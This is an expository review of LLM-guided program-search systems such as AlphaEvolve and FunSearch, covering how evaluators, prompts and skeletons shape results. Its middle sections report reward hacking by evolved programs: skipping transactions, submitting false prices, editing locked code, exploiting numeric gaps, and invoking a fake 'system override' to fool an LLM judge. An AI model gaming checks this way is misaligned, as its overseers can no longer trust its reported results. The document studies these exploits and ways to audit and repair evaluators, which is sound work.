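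These cases show why redirecting a search can be hard. Defining success at a new goal may take one line of code, but giving partial credit requires an idea of how partial solutions lead to a complete one. The distance between axes works as a measure of progress for touching cylinders, but the discrepancy problem has no equivalent. A person who replaces the evaluator often has to work out a new way to give partial credit.

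### Formal proof

Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. An author can leave a gap by writing the placeholder "sorry", and the rest of the file will still compile. But Lean treats the proof as unfinished whether the gap is one routine step or the entire theorem.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that gets partial credit from this yes-or-no checker in two ways. The system uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write proof sketches, which are Lean files that may still contain gaps.

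One source of partial credit is AlphaProof, an older theorem prover that tries to fill each gap separately. It may return a proof, a disproof or neither. A disproof is useful too, because it shows that the sketch depends on something false. In one example, AlphaProof filled three of a sketch's four gaps. Gemini assessed the fourth as too large a step and split it into three smaller claims, and AlphaProof then proved everything. This resembles the ten-step example, with Lean checking each step separately.

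The other source is a set of raters. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, repeatedly reads up to seven sketches and ranks them. Its instructions give most weight to whether the strategy could prove the full theorem. They also prefer sketches whose gaps are routine to ones whose gaps hide the main idea. A statistical model turns these rankings into a strength $\lambda$ for each sketch, and the system reports it on a scale like the one for chess players:

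$$\text{Elo} = 1200 + 400\log_{10}\lambda.$$

Under this model, a sketch rated 400 points above another is ten times as likely to rank above it as below it. The system picks parents from the 64 highest-rated sketches and gives a bonus to those it has rarely picked.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the system on 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. Each new problem required only a new theorem statement, because the raters' criteria apply to any theorem. This is retargeting in the looser sense, since the statement goes to the proposer as well as the checker.

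The ratings had clear weaknesses. On a sample of unsolved problems, the top-rated sketches often put the whole difficulty into one unproved supporting claim that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Explicit instructions against this did not stop it. Other highly rated sketches relied on "known results" that did not exist. These sketches wasted effort, but they could not lead to false proofs being accepted, because Lean had to verify every final proof.

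The team then tested simpler versions on the nine solved problems. The simplest had no archive, ratings or AlphaProof. In each of many independent runs, Gemini edited a proof, received Lean's error messages after every edit, and wrote notes for its next session. This version solved all nine problems. The full system was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems but cost roughly twice as much on the rest.

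The test covers only problems that the full system had already solved, so it can't show whether the simple loop would have solved fewer of the original 353 problems, or different ones. It also doesn't isolate the value of the ratings, because every version with a shared archive had them too.

Still, the simple loop succeeded without any graded score. Tsoukalas and colleagues credit stronger language models and the feedback from Lean. When they planned the study, simple loops were doing poorly on competition problems. Lean's error messages identify the step that failed, which is far more useful than learning only that the proof failed. Each session also starts from the previous session's sketch, so partial progress builds up, with the model rather than a score determining what is kept.

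FunSearch's prompts contained only earlier programs, so its model did not see error messages. The need for a graded score therefore depends partly on the model and the feedback it gets. A pass-or-fail score may be enough if the model receives detailed error messages and is strong enough to act on them.

### When each test is expensive

The evaluator also has to give partial credit often enough to guide the search. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how long it takes to check different kinds of result. Checking AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication method takes less than a thousandth of a second, and checking the 593 spheres takes about 0.6 seconds. One full-scale simulation of a data-centre network takes 11 to 27 hours, and an early reading on a battery-charging method takes about four days of charging and discharging a real cell.

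One remedy is an evaluation cascade, which AlphaEvolve allows, where each program must pass tests that use little compute before it reaches those that use more. Passing a bad program to the next stage wastes one larger test, while rejecting a good one loses that program and everything the proposer might have built on it. It therefore makes sense to set a low passing threshold at first.

The quick test can be a rougher version of the real one. For a problem about where certain functions change sign, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast evaluator that used rounded arithmetic and a slower one that used exact fractions. For another problem, they checked polynomials at fewer points during the search than afterwards. Programs can score well on rough tests by exploiting the rounding or the gaps between points, so the final check has to be exact.

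If no rough version exists, a proxy evaluator can predict the result of the expensive test from past results. But the search may move away from the programs on which the proxy was reliable. This happened when Liu and colleagues trained a proxy on variants close to a natural fluorescent protein and used it to guide a search among more distant ones. The proxy's predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

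Their system, Janus, keeps changing the proxies as the search moves. A language model writes each proxy as a short program that draws on knowledge of the subject, and the system fits the program's adjustable numbers to real test results. In one trial, the task was to predict how many computers could send data at once before a network became congested. With only 12 simulations as data, a proxy written by the model was off by an average of half a position in the ordered list of sender counts tested. The best conventional statistical method was off by more than two positions.

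Janus judges proxies mainly by whether they rank the best programs highest, because accurate scores for bad programs don't help the search. It also records which proxies have been accurate for which kinds of program. Most importantly, a program must pass the real test before it can become a parent. AlphaProof Nexus lacks this safeguard, since its unfinished sketches become parents based on their ratings.

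Liu and colleagues tried Janus on five design tasks, including battery charging, chemical reactors and stock control for perishable goods. On average, it achieved 99% of the improvement of an otherwise similar search without proxies, using 59.1% fewer real tests. The 59.1% figure excludes the extra language model calls needed to write and update the proxies, so the method is worthwhile when a real test uses far more resources than a call.

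### When the score is noisy

Some evaluators give the same program a different score each time. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* using agent scaffolds, which are programs that answer a question by making a series of calls to a language model. A scaffold might ask for a solution, then a critique, then a revision. Its score is the share of questions it gets right, which varies from run to run because the model's answers vary too.

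GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, answered questions from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. Three methods searched for a good scaffold: ADAS, a system built to design scaffolds; ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve; and independent sampling of 50 scaffolds. The searches used the 2024 questions, with each question run three times. The researchers then tested each method's best scaffold on the 2025 questions. They compared the results with majority vote, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

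All three searches picked scaffolds that did worse than majority vote on the 2025 questions. The scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the 2024 and 2025 questions, while majority vote's fell by about 5. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would affect every method. The rest of the fall came from how the searches chose scaffolds. Gideoni and colleagues ran the winning scaffolds ten times on the 2024 questions, and their scores dropped there as well.

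Gideoni and colleagues estimate that bringing the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy down to half a point takes more than 60 runs of each question. Since the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, three runs leave it at about 2.2 points. By a rough calculation, the highest scorer among 50 equally good scaffolds would then beat its true accuracy by about 5 points through luck alone. Majority vote's score isn't inflated in this way, because nobody picked it for having the highest score.

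In an evolutionary search, a program that scores well by luck can keep its high score in the archive, repeatedly become a parent, and block better programs whose scores are accurate.

Running every scaffold 60 times would cost 20 times as much as running it three times, and a single evaluation already costs $1 to $10 with typical models. Gideoni and colleagues recommend a cascade, in which only the top 20% get extra runs. For example, giving every scaffold three runs and the best fifth ten more averages five runs per scaffold, which costs half as much as giving every scaffold ten.

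Another recommendation is to rank scaffolds by the probability of dominance, the chance that a single run of one scaffold beats a single run of every other. Suppose one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the rest of the time. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but the first wins nine times out of ten. The first is better for someone who wants a dependable tool, and the second for someone who wants the most correct answers over many runs.

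With both changes, independent sampling found a scaffold that beat all the earlier ones on the 2025 questions but only did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. Better measurement kept the search from choosing a poor scaffold.

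## Checking that a high score means the task was done

Running a program several times exposes a lucky score but not a flaw in the evaluator, because a program that exploits the flaw gets the same high score every time. Such a program, called a scorer exploit, scores well without doing the intended task. Researchers also call this reward hacking, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes it as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. In one user's search, the model wrote a new type of list and redefined "length" for it.

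Keeping only the highest-scoring program makes a rare exploit much more likely to be the final result. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is an exploit that outscores every legitimate program. Someone who reads 100 proposals at random has a 1% chance of seeing an exploit, but the highest scorer out of 8,000 will be one 55% of the time, because it only takes one exploit among them.

The archive then makes this problem worse, as it does with lucky scores. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if one program with an inflated score dominates the choice of parents, its trick spreads through the population.

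### An audit of 600 runs

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) looked for exploits while comparing evolution with independent sampling at equal cost. They had logs from five tasks and three search methods: OpenEvolve (an open-source version of AlphaEvolve) and two newer systems, EvoX and AdaEvolve. Each method ran 40 times on each task, with 200 proposals per run, using GPT-5 mini.

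One task was to order 300 database transactions so that they finish as quickly as possible. Transactions that need the same data delay each other, so a good order keeps them apart. AdaEvolve's best program scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling, but it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions.

The task comes from a collection that grew out of *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that computer-systems problems suit program search because solutions are easy to check, such as by verifying that a load balancer has scheduled all its tasks. The evaluator for this task did not count the transactions in each schedule, though that would have been just as easy. The paper also treats the highest throughput and the shortest total time as the same goal, which is true only if every schedule contains the same transactions.

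In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates received the score it produced. Oved and colleagues reran the leading programs and counted only those that scheduled all 300 transactions. AdaEvolve's advantage fell from 5.06 to 1.02, and OpenEvolve's from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX stayed at 1.04 because the best program in each of its 40 runs was valid. The audit moved EvoX from last place to first, though the remaining differences are too small to mean much.

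In three runs, the audit found that every program near the top of the archive used the exploit, so Oved and colleagues dropped those runs. The corrected figure of 1.02 describes the legitimate programs that happened to survive. With a sound evaluator, AdaEvolve would have used those runs to improve legitimate programs and might have done somewhat better.

A second exploit was harder to catch. In the Cloudcast task, a program plans how to copy data to several cloud regions at the lowest cost. The simulator priced each plan using network data the program submitted, not the network it was given, so a plan could deliver everything and be priced at a fraction of its true cost. Only comparing the submitted network with the original reveals this, because all the data still arrives and rerunning the program gives the same false price. One such program had the top score among EvoX's runs on this task.

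The table lists all of the audit's findings. The last column gives the best evolved score divided by the score from independent sampling, before and after the audit, for the method most affected.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 | 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | a false price | 2 of 113 | 1.08 to 1.05 |
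| Cloudcast | no data delivered | 2 of 113 | under 0.1% |
| PRISM (scheduling requests to a language model) | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 | none, filtered out |
| Circle packing | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | none |
| Heilbronn problem (spreading out points) | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | none |

The most common exploit, on PRISM, did no damage. The logs recorded the share of requests that each program served, so the researchers could exclude the programs that used it without running anything again. The two mathematical tasks had no exploits because their evaluators check that the output is valid before scoring it.

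When Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the 118 winning transaction schedulers skipped transactions, though three Cloudcast winners gave false prices. This is weak evidence that Gemini is less prone to the scheduling exploit, because if both models were equally prone, all three cases of skipped transactions would still come from GPT-5 mini about one time in eight.

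### Leaky verifiers in mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues met the same problem and call it a "cheating phenomenon". One cause is that the evaluator checks a condition only at sample points when it has to hold everywhere. For example, the function $(x-0.5)^2-0.04$ is positive at every whole number, so an evaluator that checks only whole numbers would accept it as positive everywhere, even though it is negative between 0.3 and 0.7.

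A finer grid makes the gaps smaller, but a bound on the slope can close them completely. If the sample points are a distance $h$ apart, the function is at least $m$ at each of them, and its slope is never steeper than $L$, then between the points it cannot fall below

$$m-\frac{Lh}{2}.$$

If that number is positive, the function is positive everywhere in the range.

Georgiev and colleagues used a bound of this kind to repair the evaluator for a network problem. The problem is to find the smallest possible share of three-node groups that form triangles in a large network with a given share of its possible links. Plotting this minimum against the share of links gives a curve. Each program produced 100 networks, which gave 100 points on or above the curve. The evaluator joined these points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which the search tried to minimize.

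AlphaEvolve's search soon reached an area smaller than the proven minimum. The true curve, which gives the smallest possible share of triangles for each share of links, bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two valid points can pass below it. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that these lines cut off as much of each bulge as possible. For example, a network with half the possible links need not contain any triangles, while in one with two thirds of them the share of triangles must be at least 2/9. A straight line between these two points gives 0.111 at the halfway mark, where the true minimum is 0.119.

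The repaired evaluator used the facts that the curve never goes down and never rises more steeply than a slope of 3. From each point, it drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right. The true curve cannot lie above any of these lines, so no choice of networks can produce an area smaller than the true one. With this score, the search converged on the correct curve.

The team noticed the error only because mathematicians had already solved the problem. If the problem had still been open, the team could have mistaken an impossible score for a discovery.

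Several of their other evaluators needed similar care:

- In the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function. It eventually found highly irregular ones that fooled the numerical integration and got impossibly high scores. The team would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, which leave much less room for such errors.
- Another problem asks for a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. Terence Tao writes in a blog post about the study, *math discovery at scale* (2025), that the first evaluator allowed a small error in the distances, and AlphaEvolve took advantage of it. The score described in the study divides the error by the square of the shortest side, so crowding the corners together no longer helps. The search then found polygons with three equidistant corners, which mathematicians already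 knew about, but none with four.
- A third problem asks for the largest solid object that can get around two corners in a corridor. Standard geometry software built up errors over thousands of steps, so the team wrote code that tracks which points of the object stay inside the corridor. This gave a guaranteed volume of at least 1.81, compared with an estimate of 1.84. The two earlier candidates had estimated volumes of about 1.74 and 1.77, so the improvement survived the stricter check.

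Language models are especially easy to exploit as evaluators. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that solve a logic puzzle by questioning three guards, one of whom always lies. A cheap language model played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the complicated questions confused the model. Later programs earned the full $110 without solving the puzzle as set, by telling the guard that a system override required it to answer truthfully.

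### Finding and repairing the flaws

The easiest precaution is to record how much of the task each program completed. Oved and colleagues write that storing one coverage number per candidate would have made all of their re-runs unnecessary. This takes a few lines of code for someone who knows what to count.

If nobody recorded it, the next best option is to re-run the winning programs under a separate check. The audit went through each run in order and re-ran a program only if its score beat the best valid score so far. That took about six re-runs per run instead of 200. (If 200 scores arrive in random order, the expected number of new records is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/200, also about six.) This avoids fewer re-runs where an exploit has spread, because every copy needs checking. A person has to write the check, which should not share code with the evaluator, or it may have the same flaw. *LLM-Guided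 Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a search that had an independent verifier from the start.

Held-out tests catch programs that fit only the cases used in the search. For a task about renting cheap cloud machines that can disappear at any moment, Cheng and colleagues used 30% of their recorded data during the search and the full set for the final result, though leaving that 30% out of the final test would have been stricter. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The classifiers improved less on the test data than their scores during the search suggested. Setting data aside is quick when there is plenty, but collecting more can be slow. Held-out data also doesn't reveal a loophole that works on every case, such as skipping transactions, because the program will score just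 as well on new data.

Mathematical evaluators may need exact fractions or proven bounds, and this repair takes the most expertise. Replacing rounded arithmetic with fractions is mostly programming, but the fix for the triangle problem required knowing how steep the curve could be.

A second language model can look for exploits too. AlphaEvolve's developers listed common patterns of reward hacking in a prompt, which a "critique agent" uses to examine a user's setup before the search begins. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that this caught common problems, but new exploits still often appeared during the search. Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering*, has a separate agent read every program that passes evaluation and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. This review uses more computing but little human time, and the agent can be wrong.

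Once someone finds an exploit, they have to repair the evaluator and usually restart the search. For example, in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), the programs decided which parts of a language model's working memory to keep within a fixed budget. The evaluator never checked that the number of items kept matched the budget, and the search exploited this. The researchers fixed the evaluator with a single line of code, corrected the evolved programs, and tested them again on the full benchmark.

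A second exploit in the same project changed code that was supposed to be locked. OpenEvolve marks the part of a file that the model may edit, but it doesn't enforce the markers when the model submits a list of edits, and its standard prompt doesn't mention them. Restoring the locked code before every evaluation would prevent this. The researchers instead used an earlier program that the search had discarded, which is a good reason to save every proposal.

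Rescoring the archive with the repaired evaluator is quicker than restarting, but it works only if the archive still has enough programs that don't exploit the flaw. A restart is often affordable anyway. The case studies by Cheng and colleagues took at most 12 hours and about $20 each. The human work is the larger burden, though published estimates don't separate repairs from the rest of the setup. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the whole setup, including prompts and evaluators, takes a few hours to a few days per problem. One AlphaEvolve user said that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes". *ThetaEvolve* (2025), a paper on a similar system, says that people have to design an "unhackable" evaluator by hand.

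### When the score and the goal differ

The evaluator in the transaction search rewarded schedules that finished quickly, but the intended goal was to finish all 300 transactions quickly. The search beat independent sampling fivefold on the evaluator's score, but by only 2% on the intended goal. It would have easily passed a retargeting test based only on the evaluator's score, so such a test also needs a separate check that plays no part in the search.

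A program can score well without doing the whole task, even when the prompt describes the task correctly. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The goal is to cover a square grid with as few rectangles as possible while leaving exactly one cell in each row and column uncovered. They asked for a method that works for grids of every size, but their evaluator tested only grids whose side length is a perfect square, such as 25 or 36. AlphaEvolve found the best possible tiling for every perfect square, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent.

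Changing the goal also means replacing the evaluator, which can bring back the problem of loopholes. An evaluator used in many searches has probably had its worst loopholes closed, but its replacement has not yet been used in any. One way to test the replacement is to try it first on a version of the problem with a known answer, as in the triangle problem, where a score better than the proven optimum reveals a flaw.

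## Supplying the skeleton, the prompt and the starting program

Using the search for a new goal may require rewriting more than the evaluator. FunSearch is a good case study because its developers applied the same system to several problems and published most of the files they started from.

### Moving FunSearch to new problems

The cap set file contains the greedy skeleton, the constant seed function, and a short function that runs the skeleton and returns the size of the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote files of the same form for three other mathematical problems.

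*Admissible sets* gave the better bounds on how fast cap sets grow. They also consist of vectors of 0s, 1s and 2s, but follow different rules. In the version FunSearch searched, every vector has the same number of nonzero entries, and no two vectors have them in exactly the same positions. Any three vectors must also have a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or where exactly two of them are 0. The new skeleton includes a table for working out which vectors are ruled out by any two vectors already chosen.

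The *cycle graphs* problem comes from information theory. Symbols are arranged in a ring, and a noisy channel can confuse each symbol with its neighbours. The task is to find the largest set of *n*-symbol messages in which no message can be mistaken for another. The skeleton is almost the same as the one for cap sets, except for the line that works out which candidates the latest choice rules out. With 11 symbols and messages of length four, FunSearch found a set of 754 messages, up from the previous record of 748.

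The *corners problem* asks for large sets of points that avoid the pattern (*x*, *y*), (*x* + *d*, *y*), (*x*, *y* + *d*). FunSearch looked for a related kind of set that gives a lower bound on how fast the largest corner-free sets grow. The skeleton solves a system of linear inequalities to check whether a point can be added to the set, and the team wrote that part in C++. The search raised one bound from 3.391 to 3.421 and another from 7 to 7.280.

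*Online bin packing* needs a different kind of seed function. Items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next one appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The model writes a function that takes an item and the bins' remaining capacities and ranks the bins.

This problem also needs data. For one benchmark, the team generated 20 training cases with 120 items each and 20 validation cases with 250 items each. For another, it generated five training cases and five validation cases, all with 5,000 items. It excluded functions that explicitly used the number of bins, because the rule had to work on larger cases. All ten runs on the second benchmark beat the standard rules. On cases with 10,000 items, the evolved rules used on average 0.44% more bins than the ideal, compared with 3.90% for the best standard rule.

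| Problem | What the model's function ranks | What the skeleton enforces | Score | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap sets | vectors | no three add up to zero | size of the set | 30 s |
| Admissible sets | vectors with a fixed number of nonzero entries | the rules for pairs and triples | size of the set | 120 s |
| Cycle graphs | messages | no two can be confused | size of the set | 90 s (900 s for nine symbols) |
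| Corners | points | the linear inequalities | size of the set | 200 s |
| Online bin packing | bins, for each new item | each item goes into a bin with room for it | packing quality, averaged over the data | 300 s |

The first four problems all use the size of the set as their score. They differ in the skeleton's rule for which candidates may join the set, so swapping only the scoring functions between their files would not change any of the searches.

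FunSearch needed no changes to its search procedure, which kept ten islands, two programs per prompt, four samples per prompt and the same temperature settings for every problem. Only the time and memory limits and the number of evaluators depended on the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues don't say how many hours each new file took to prepare. The cycle graph file looks like a small edit to the cap set file, while the corners file required a result from a specialist paper and a solver in another language.

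### A change of score and a change of skeleton

The same supplement describes one change of goal that needed little more than a new score. FunSearch had found a full-size admissible set in 12 dimensions, and the team wanted a priority function that was easier to understand. It kept the skeleton and changed the score to

$$s = |A| - 10^{-6}\,m,$$

where $|A|$ is the size of the set and $m$ is the number of vectors left out of the set even though the function ranked them above at least one member. A low $m$ means that the function itself describes the set well and the skeleton has little to filter out. There are 531,441 vectors in 12 dimensions, so the penalty is always less than 1 and a smaller set can never win.

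The search started from the function it had already found and produced a longer one whose regularities were easier to see. Changing the score successfully redirected the search, though the new goal was very close to the old one and the starting function was already an excellent solution.

Those regularities led the team to restrict the search to symmetric sets, which produced FunSearch's best bound. This time the score stayed the same and the skeleton changed. The team replaced each group of three coordinates with one symbol with seven possible values. It then worked out which combinations of three symbols are acceptable (49 of the 84) and proved that any set built this way is admissible.

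In 24 dimensions, the new skeleton has at most 5.8 million candidates to rank. The old skeleton would have had to list 282 billion vectors before it could begin, and no evaluator could have compensated for that.

### How much credit the skeleton deserves

In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) argues that humans did more of FunSearch's work than the publicity suggested. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had written that fixing the skeleton leaves the system to write the part that is usually hardest to come up with. Davis thinks the skeleton is harder to invent, and that this is why it makes sense not to have the model work on it. He also gives "99.99% of the credit" for the symmetry step to Jordan Ellenberg, the mathematician on the team who noticed the pattern.

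The published skeletons only partly support the first objection. Davis himself calls the cap set skeleton the simplest possible greedy algorithm, and with small changes it also worked for cycle graphs. He suggests that a more sophisticated skeleton might do better. The team had tried letting the priority function take account of the vectors already chosen, and found no improvement. But FunSearch did worse when it had to write the whole ordered list of vectors without a skeleton to call its priority function.

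The search and Ellenberg also share the credit for the symmetry more evenly than Davis suggests. Fewer than 1% of full-size admissible sets in 12 dimensions have this symmetry. Three of five runs found a full-size set, and all three sets were symmetric, although the score did not reward symmetry. Ellenberg recognized the pattern and saw how to use it.

A skeleton works only if some priority function that the model can find leads to a good solution. Davis also doubts that users can often be confident of this in advance, and this point is harder to answer. The team reported success on four kinds of problem but did not say whether it had tried others.

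### The cost of setting up a classical method

A classical optimizer also takes work to set up. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared FunSearch with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula. To use the solver, a person has to write the rules for admissible sets as a formula. The same solver can be used on other problems, but someone has to write a new formula for each.

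For each problem size, the team ran 1,024 copies of the solver in parallel for at least 50 hours, each starting from a different assignment of ten variables. With the plain formula, the solver found a full-size set in 9 dimensions but failed in 10. FunSearch, with its general skeleton, succeeded in every case up to 12 dimensions and failed in 15.

The mathematician Fred Tyrrell had earlier used small examples and what he called "a healthy dose of educated guesswork" to devise extra constraints that narrow the solver's search. The team tried three sets of these constraints and reported the best results. With the constraints, the solver reached 11 dimensions, still short of what FunSearch had managed without them. FunSearch reached 15 dimensions only after the team restricted it to symmetric sets.

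FunSearch saved people the guesswork in up to 12 dimensions. Its contribution in 15 dimensions is less clear, because the result also depended on a symmetry constraint that people had worked out. That constraint might have helped a SAT solver just as much, but the comparison does not include a solver that used it.

Hand-written mutation rules also take work to set up. The team tuned its rules using known solutions as a guide, which someone facing a new problem would not have.

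### Choosing what to search over

AlphaEvolve can change much more code than FunSearch, but a person still decides what kind of object its programs should produce. Gideoni and colleagues used the uncertainty inequality to test how much this choice matters. The problem concerns a function $f$ and its Fourier transform $\hat f$, which describes $f$ as a mixture of waves. Let $A(f)$ be the distance from zero beyond which $f$ is never negative. The task is to minimize the product $A(f)\,A(\hat f)$ over functions $f$ that are symmetric about zero, with neither $f(0)$ nor $\hat f(0)$ positive.

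There are infinitely many such functions, so a person has to choose a family to search. AlphaEvolve used

$$f(x) = e^{-\pi x^2}\sum_{n=0}^{3}\alpha_n H_{4n}\!\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x\right),$$

where each $H_{4n}$ is a standard polynomial of degree $4n$, called a Hermite polynomial, and the program has to find good coefficients $\alpha_n$. These functions are equal to their own Fourier transforms, which makes the conditions easy to meet. Mathematicians had used the same family to reach 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve improved this to 0.3521.

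Gideoni and colleagues extended the sum from $n=3$ to $n=7$ and rescaled the polynomials, because the originals caused numerical errors at high degrees. They ran ShinkaEvolve and two simpler methods, one of them independent sampling, on both versions, with a budget of $20 per run. All three methods reached 0.3521 with the old family and 0.3482 with the new one. Changing the family improved the result by 0.0039, about 20 times the improvement from searching the old family.

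The new family contains the old one, so its best value could not have been worse. The choice of search method mattered surprisingly little. It also mattered little when the researchers restricted a problem. In circle packing, the task is to fit 26 circles into a square of side 1 and maximize the sum of their radii. The best known sum is about 2.636, but when the researchers capped each radius at 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514.

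Gideoni and colleagues enlarged the family for only one problem, and doing so may help less on other problems. But the example shows that a search can seem to have reached its limit when it has only exhausted the family someone chose for it. If the goal changes, the old family may contain no good solutions.

### What the prompt contributes

FunSearch gave its model little more than two earlier functions. Davis writes that the prompt never identified the problem, so even a superhuman mathematician in the model's place could not have used their knowledge. This is slightly too strong for cap sets, because the seed function's description includes the words "cap set". The description for admissible sets mentions only "the set".

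AlphaEvolve and similar systems describe the problem in the prompt, so the wording can affect the result. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known sum of radii, a suggestion to use circles of different sizes with the larger ones towards the middle, and recommendations for particular optimization routines. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this expert prompt and three times with a minimal prompt that contained only the task, the required format and the rules for a valid packing. The seed program and all other settings were the same. All three runs with the expert prompt reached the best sum that ShinkaEvolve's developers had reported, but only one run with the minimal prompt did.

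Six runs are too few to be sure that the prompts made a difference. If they made none, all three expert runs would still be among the four successes one time in five.

The expert prompt did not help the two simpler methods. The best sum fell from 2.632 to 2.626 with independent sampling, and from 2.636 to 2.621 with the method that gives the model a few randomly chosen programs from the previous round. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the advice after seeing the mistakes their own system made. If so, good advice may depend on the search system as well as the goal. The differences are small, though, and some of the decline could be chance.

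A single fact can also change the outcome. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets. These sets lie in a plane of $q^2$ points, whose coordinates come from a number system with $q$ elements. A set is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. When $q$ is a perfect square, mathematicians know how to build one with about $q^2 - q^{3/2}$ points.

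Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets that left out on the order of $q\log q$ points. The team then repeated the experiment with the hint that a construction with about $q^2-q^{3/2}$ points was possible, but didn't explain how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of $q^{3/2}$ points, and it eventually found several constructions of the size in the hint. For $q = 101^2 = 10{,}201$, $q\log q$ is about 94,000 and $q^{3/2}$ is about a million.

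The hint did not change the score of any program. It may have led the model to use a published construction or to abandon an approach that was still making small gains. Georgiev and colleagues don't test these explanations. Someone can give such a hint only if they already know what size is possible, which is rarely true of an open problem.

They also gave AlphaEvolve hints from a paper containing a complicated construction. After a few hundred rounds, it reproduced the construction and slightly improved on it for small cases. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve "always performed much better" when the user was an expert in the subject. Good advice in the prompt almost always helped, and the system tended to keep the main idea of the advice and get as much out of it as it could. These are the judgements of experienced users rather than the results of a controlled comparison, but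 the Nikodym experiment and the earlier hint on the discrepancy problem are both consistent with them.

### Hours or months of human work

Georgiev and colleagues spent a few hours setting up each problem. They expect that a traditional approach would take much longer without existing code or knowledge, but they did not time one. Their figure is also hard to reconcile with the many months that specialists needed in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*.

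The two accounts probably measure different things. The few hours cover one more problem for people who already know the system, while the months include learning how to use it. One lesson was that search mode works better than directly requesting a good arrangement of touching spheres. Someone who has learned this can apply it to the next problem in minutes. Georgiev and colleagues say they too got better at prompting with practice. One of them, Adam Zsolt Wagner, also worked on *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*.

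The AlphaEvolve team tried to pass these lessons on through an assistant, a language model that drafts the problem statement, the seed program and the evaluator from a short description. Eleven mathematicians from outside Google used it for three months. They ran more than 2,300 experiments, or about 70 per person per month, and have published several papers on the results. One of them said that without the assistant's code, "I would have never really gotten anywhere". The mathematicians could also ask the developers for help in a shared channel, so the study does not show how they would have managed with only the assistant.

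The number of experiments is high partly because the mathematicians rarely kept the first version of a problem. They typically started with a rough statement, ran it briefly, corrected it and started again, and left it running for days only when it seemed to work. A result can therefore take much more work than the estimated setup time for one experiment suggests.

In one exchange, a user wanted to slice a set of edges with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions) as possible. A developer explained that the search got too little feedback. The user proposed giving credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". The developer suggested a heavy penalty for each missed edge. The new score combined the user's knowledge of the problem with the developer's knowledge of the search.

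Cheng and colleagues, working on computer-systems research, used a simulator from an earlier paper in three of their four detailed case studies, so their estimate of a few hours to a few days does not include building one from scratch. They also extended one problem, in which a program rents cheap cloud machines in a single region, to several regions. They had to extend the simulator and write a new baseline, because nobody had published a policy for that version. The 31 doctoral students they surveyed spent about 42% of their research time designing and evaluating solutions. The search automates those two stages and leaves the rest, including building the evaluation framework, to people.

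Davis (2025) complained in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that readers could not tell how well the system works "out of the box". AlphaEvolve has many optional settings, and nobody outside the team knew how much experimentation the published results had required. Davis asked the developers to report the human time, the computing used and the number of attempts, for failures as well as successes. He also accepted that the range of problems AlphaEvolve had solved answered his earlier doubt that the method would work beyond a handful of cases.

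Later that year, Georgiev and colleagues met part of this request. They reported results for all 67 problems they tried, including failures and problems they had attempted only briefly. They also gave the average preparation time, but not the hours or the number of restarts for each problem. Gideoni and colleagues' tests with minimal prompts give a rough idea of what a plain setup can do. On the problem of placing spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, ShinkaEvolve reached 402 spheres and independent sampling 438, compared with AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget as well as more expert input, so the gap cannot be attributed to the setup alone.

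### What AlphaEvolve requires of its users

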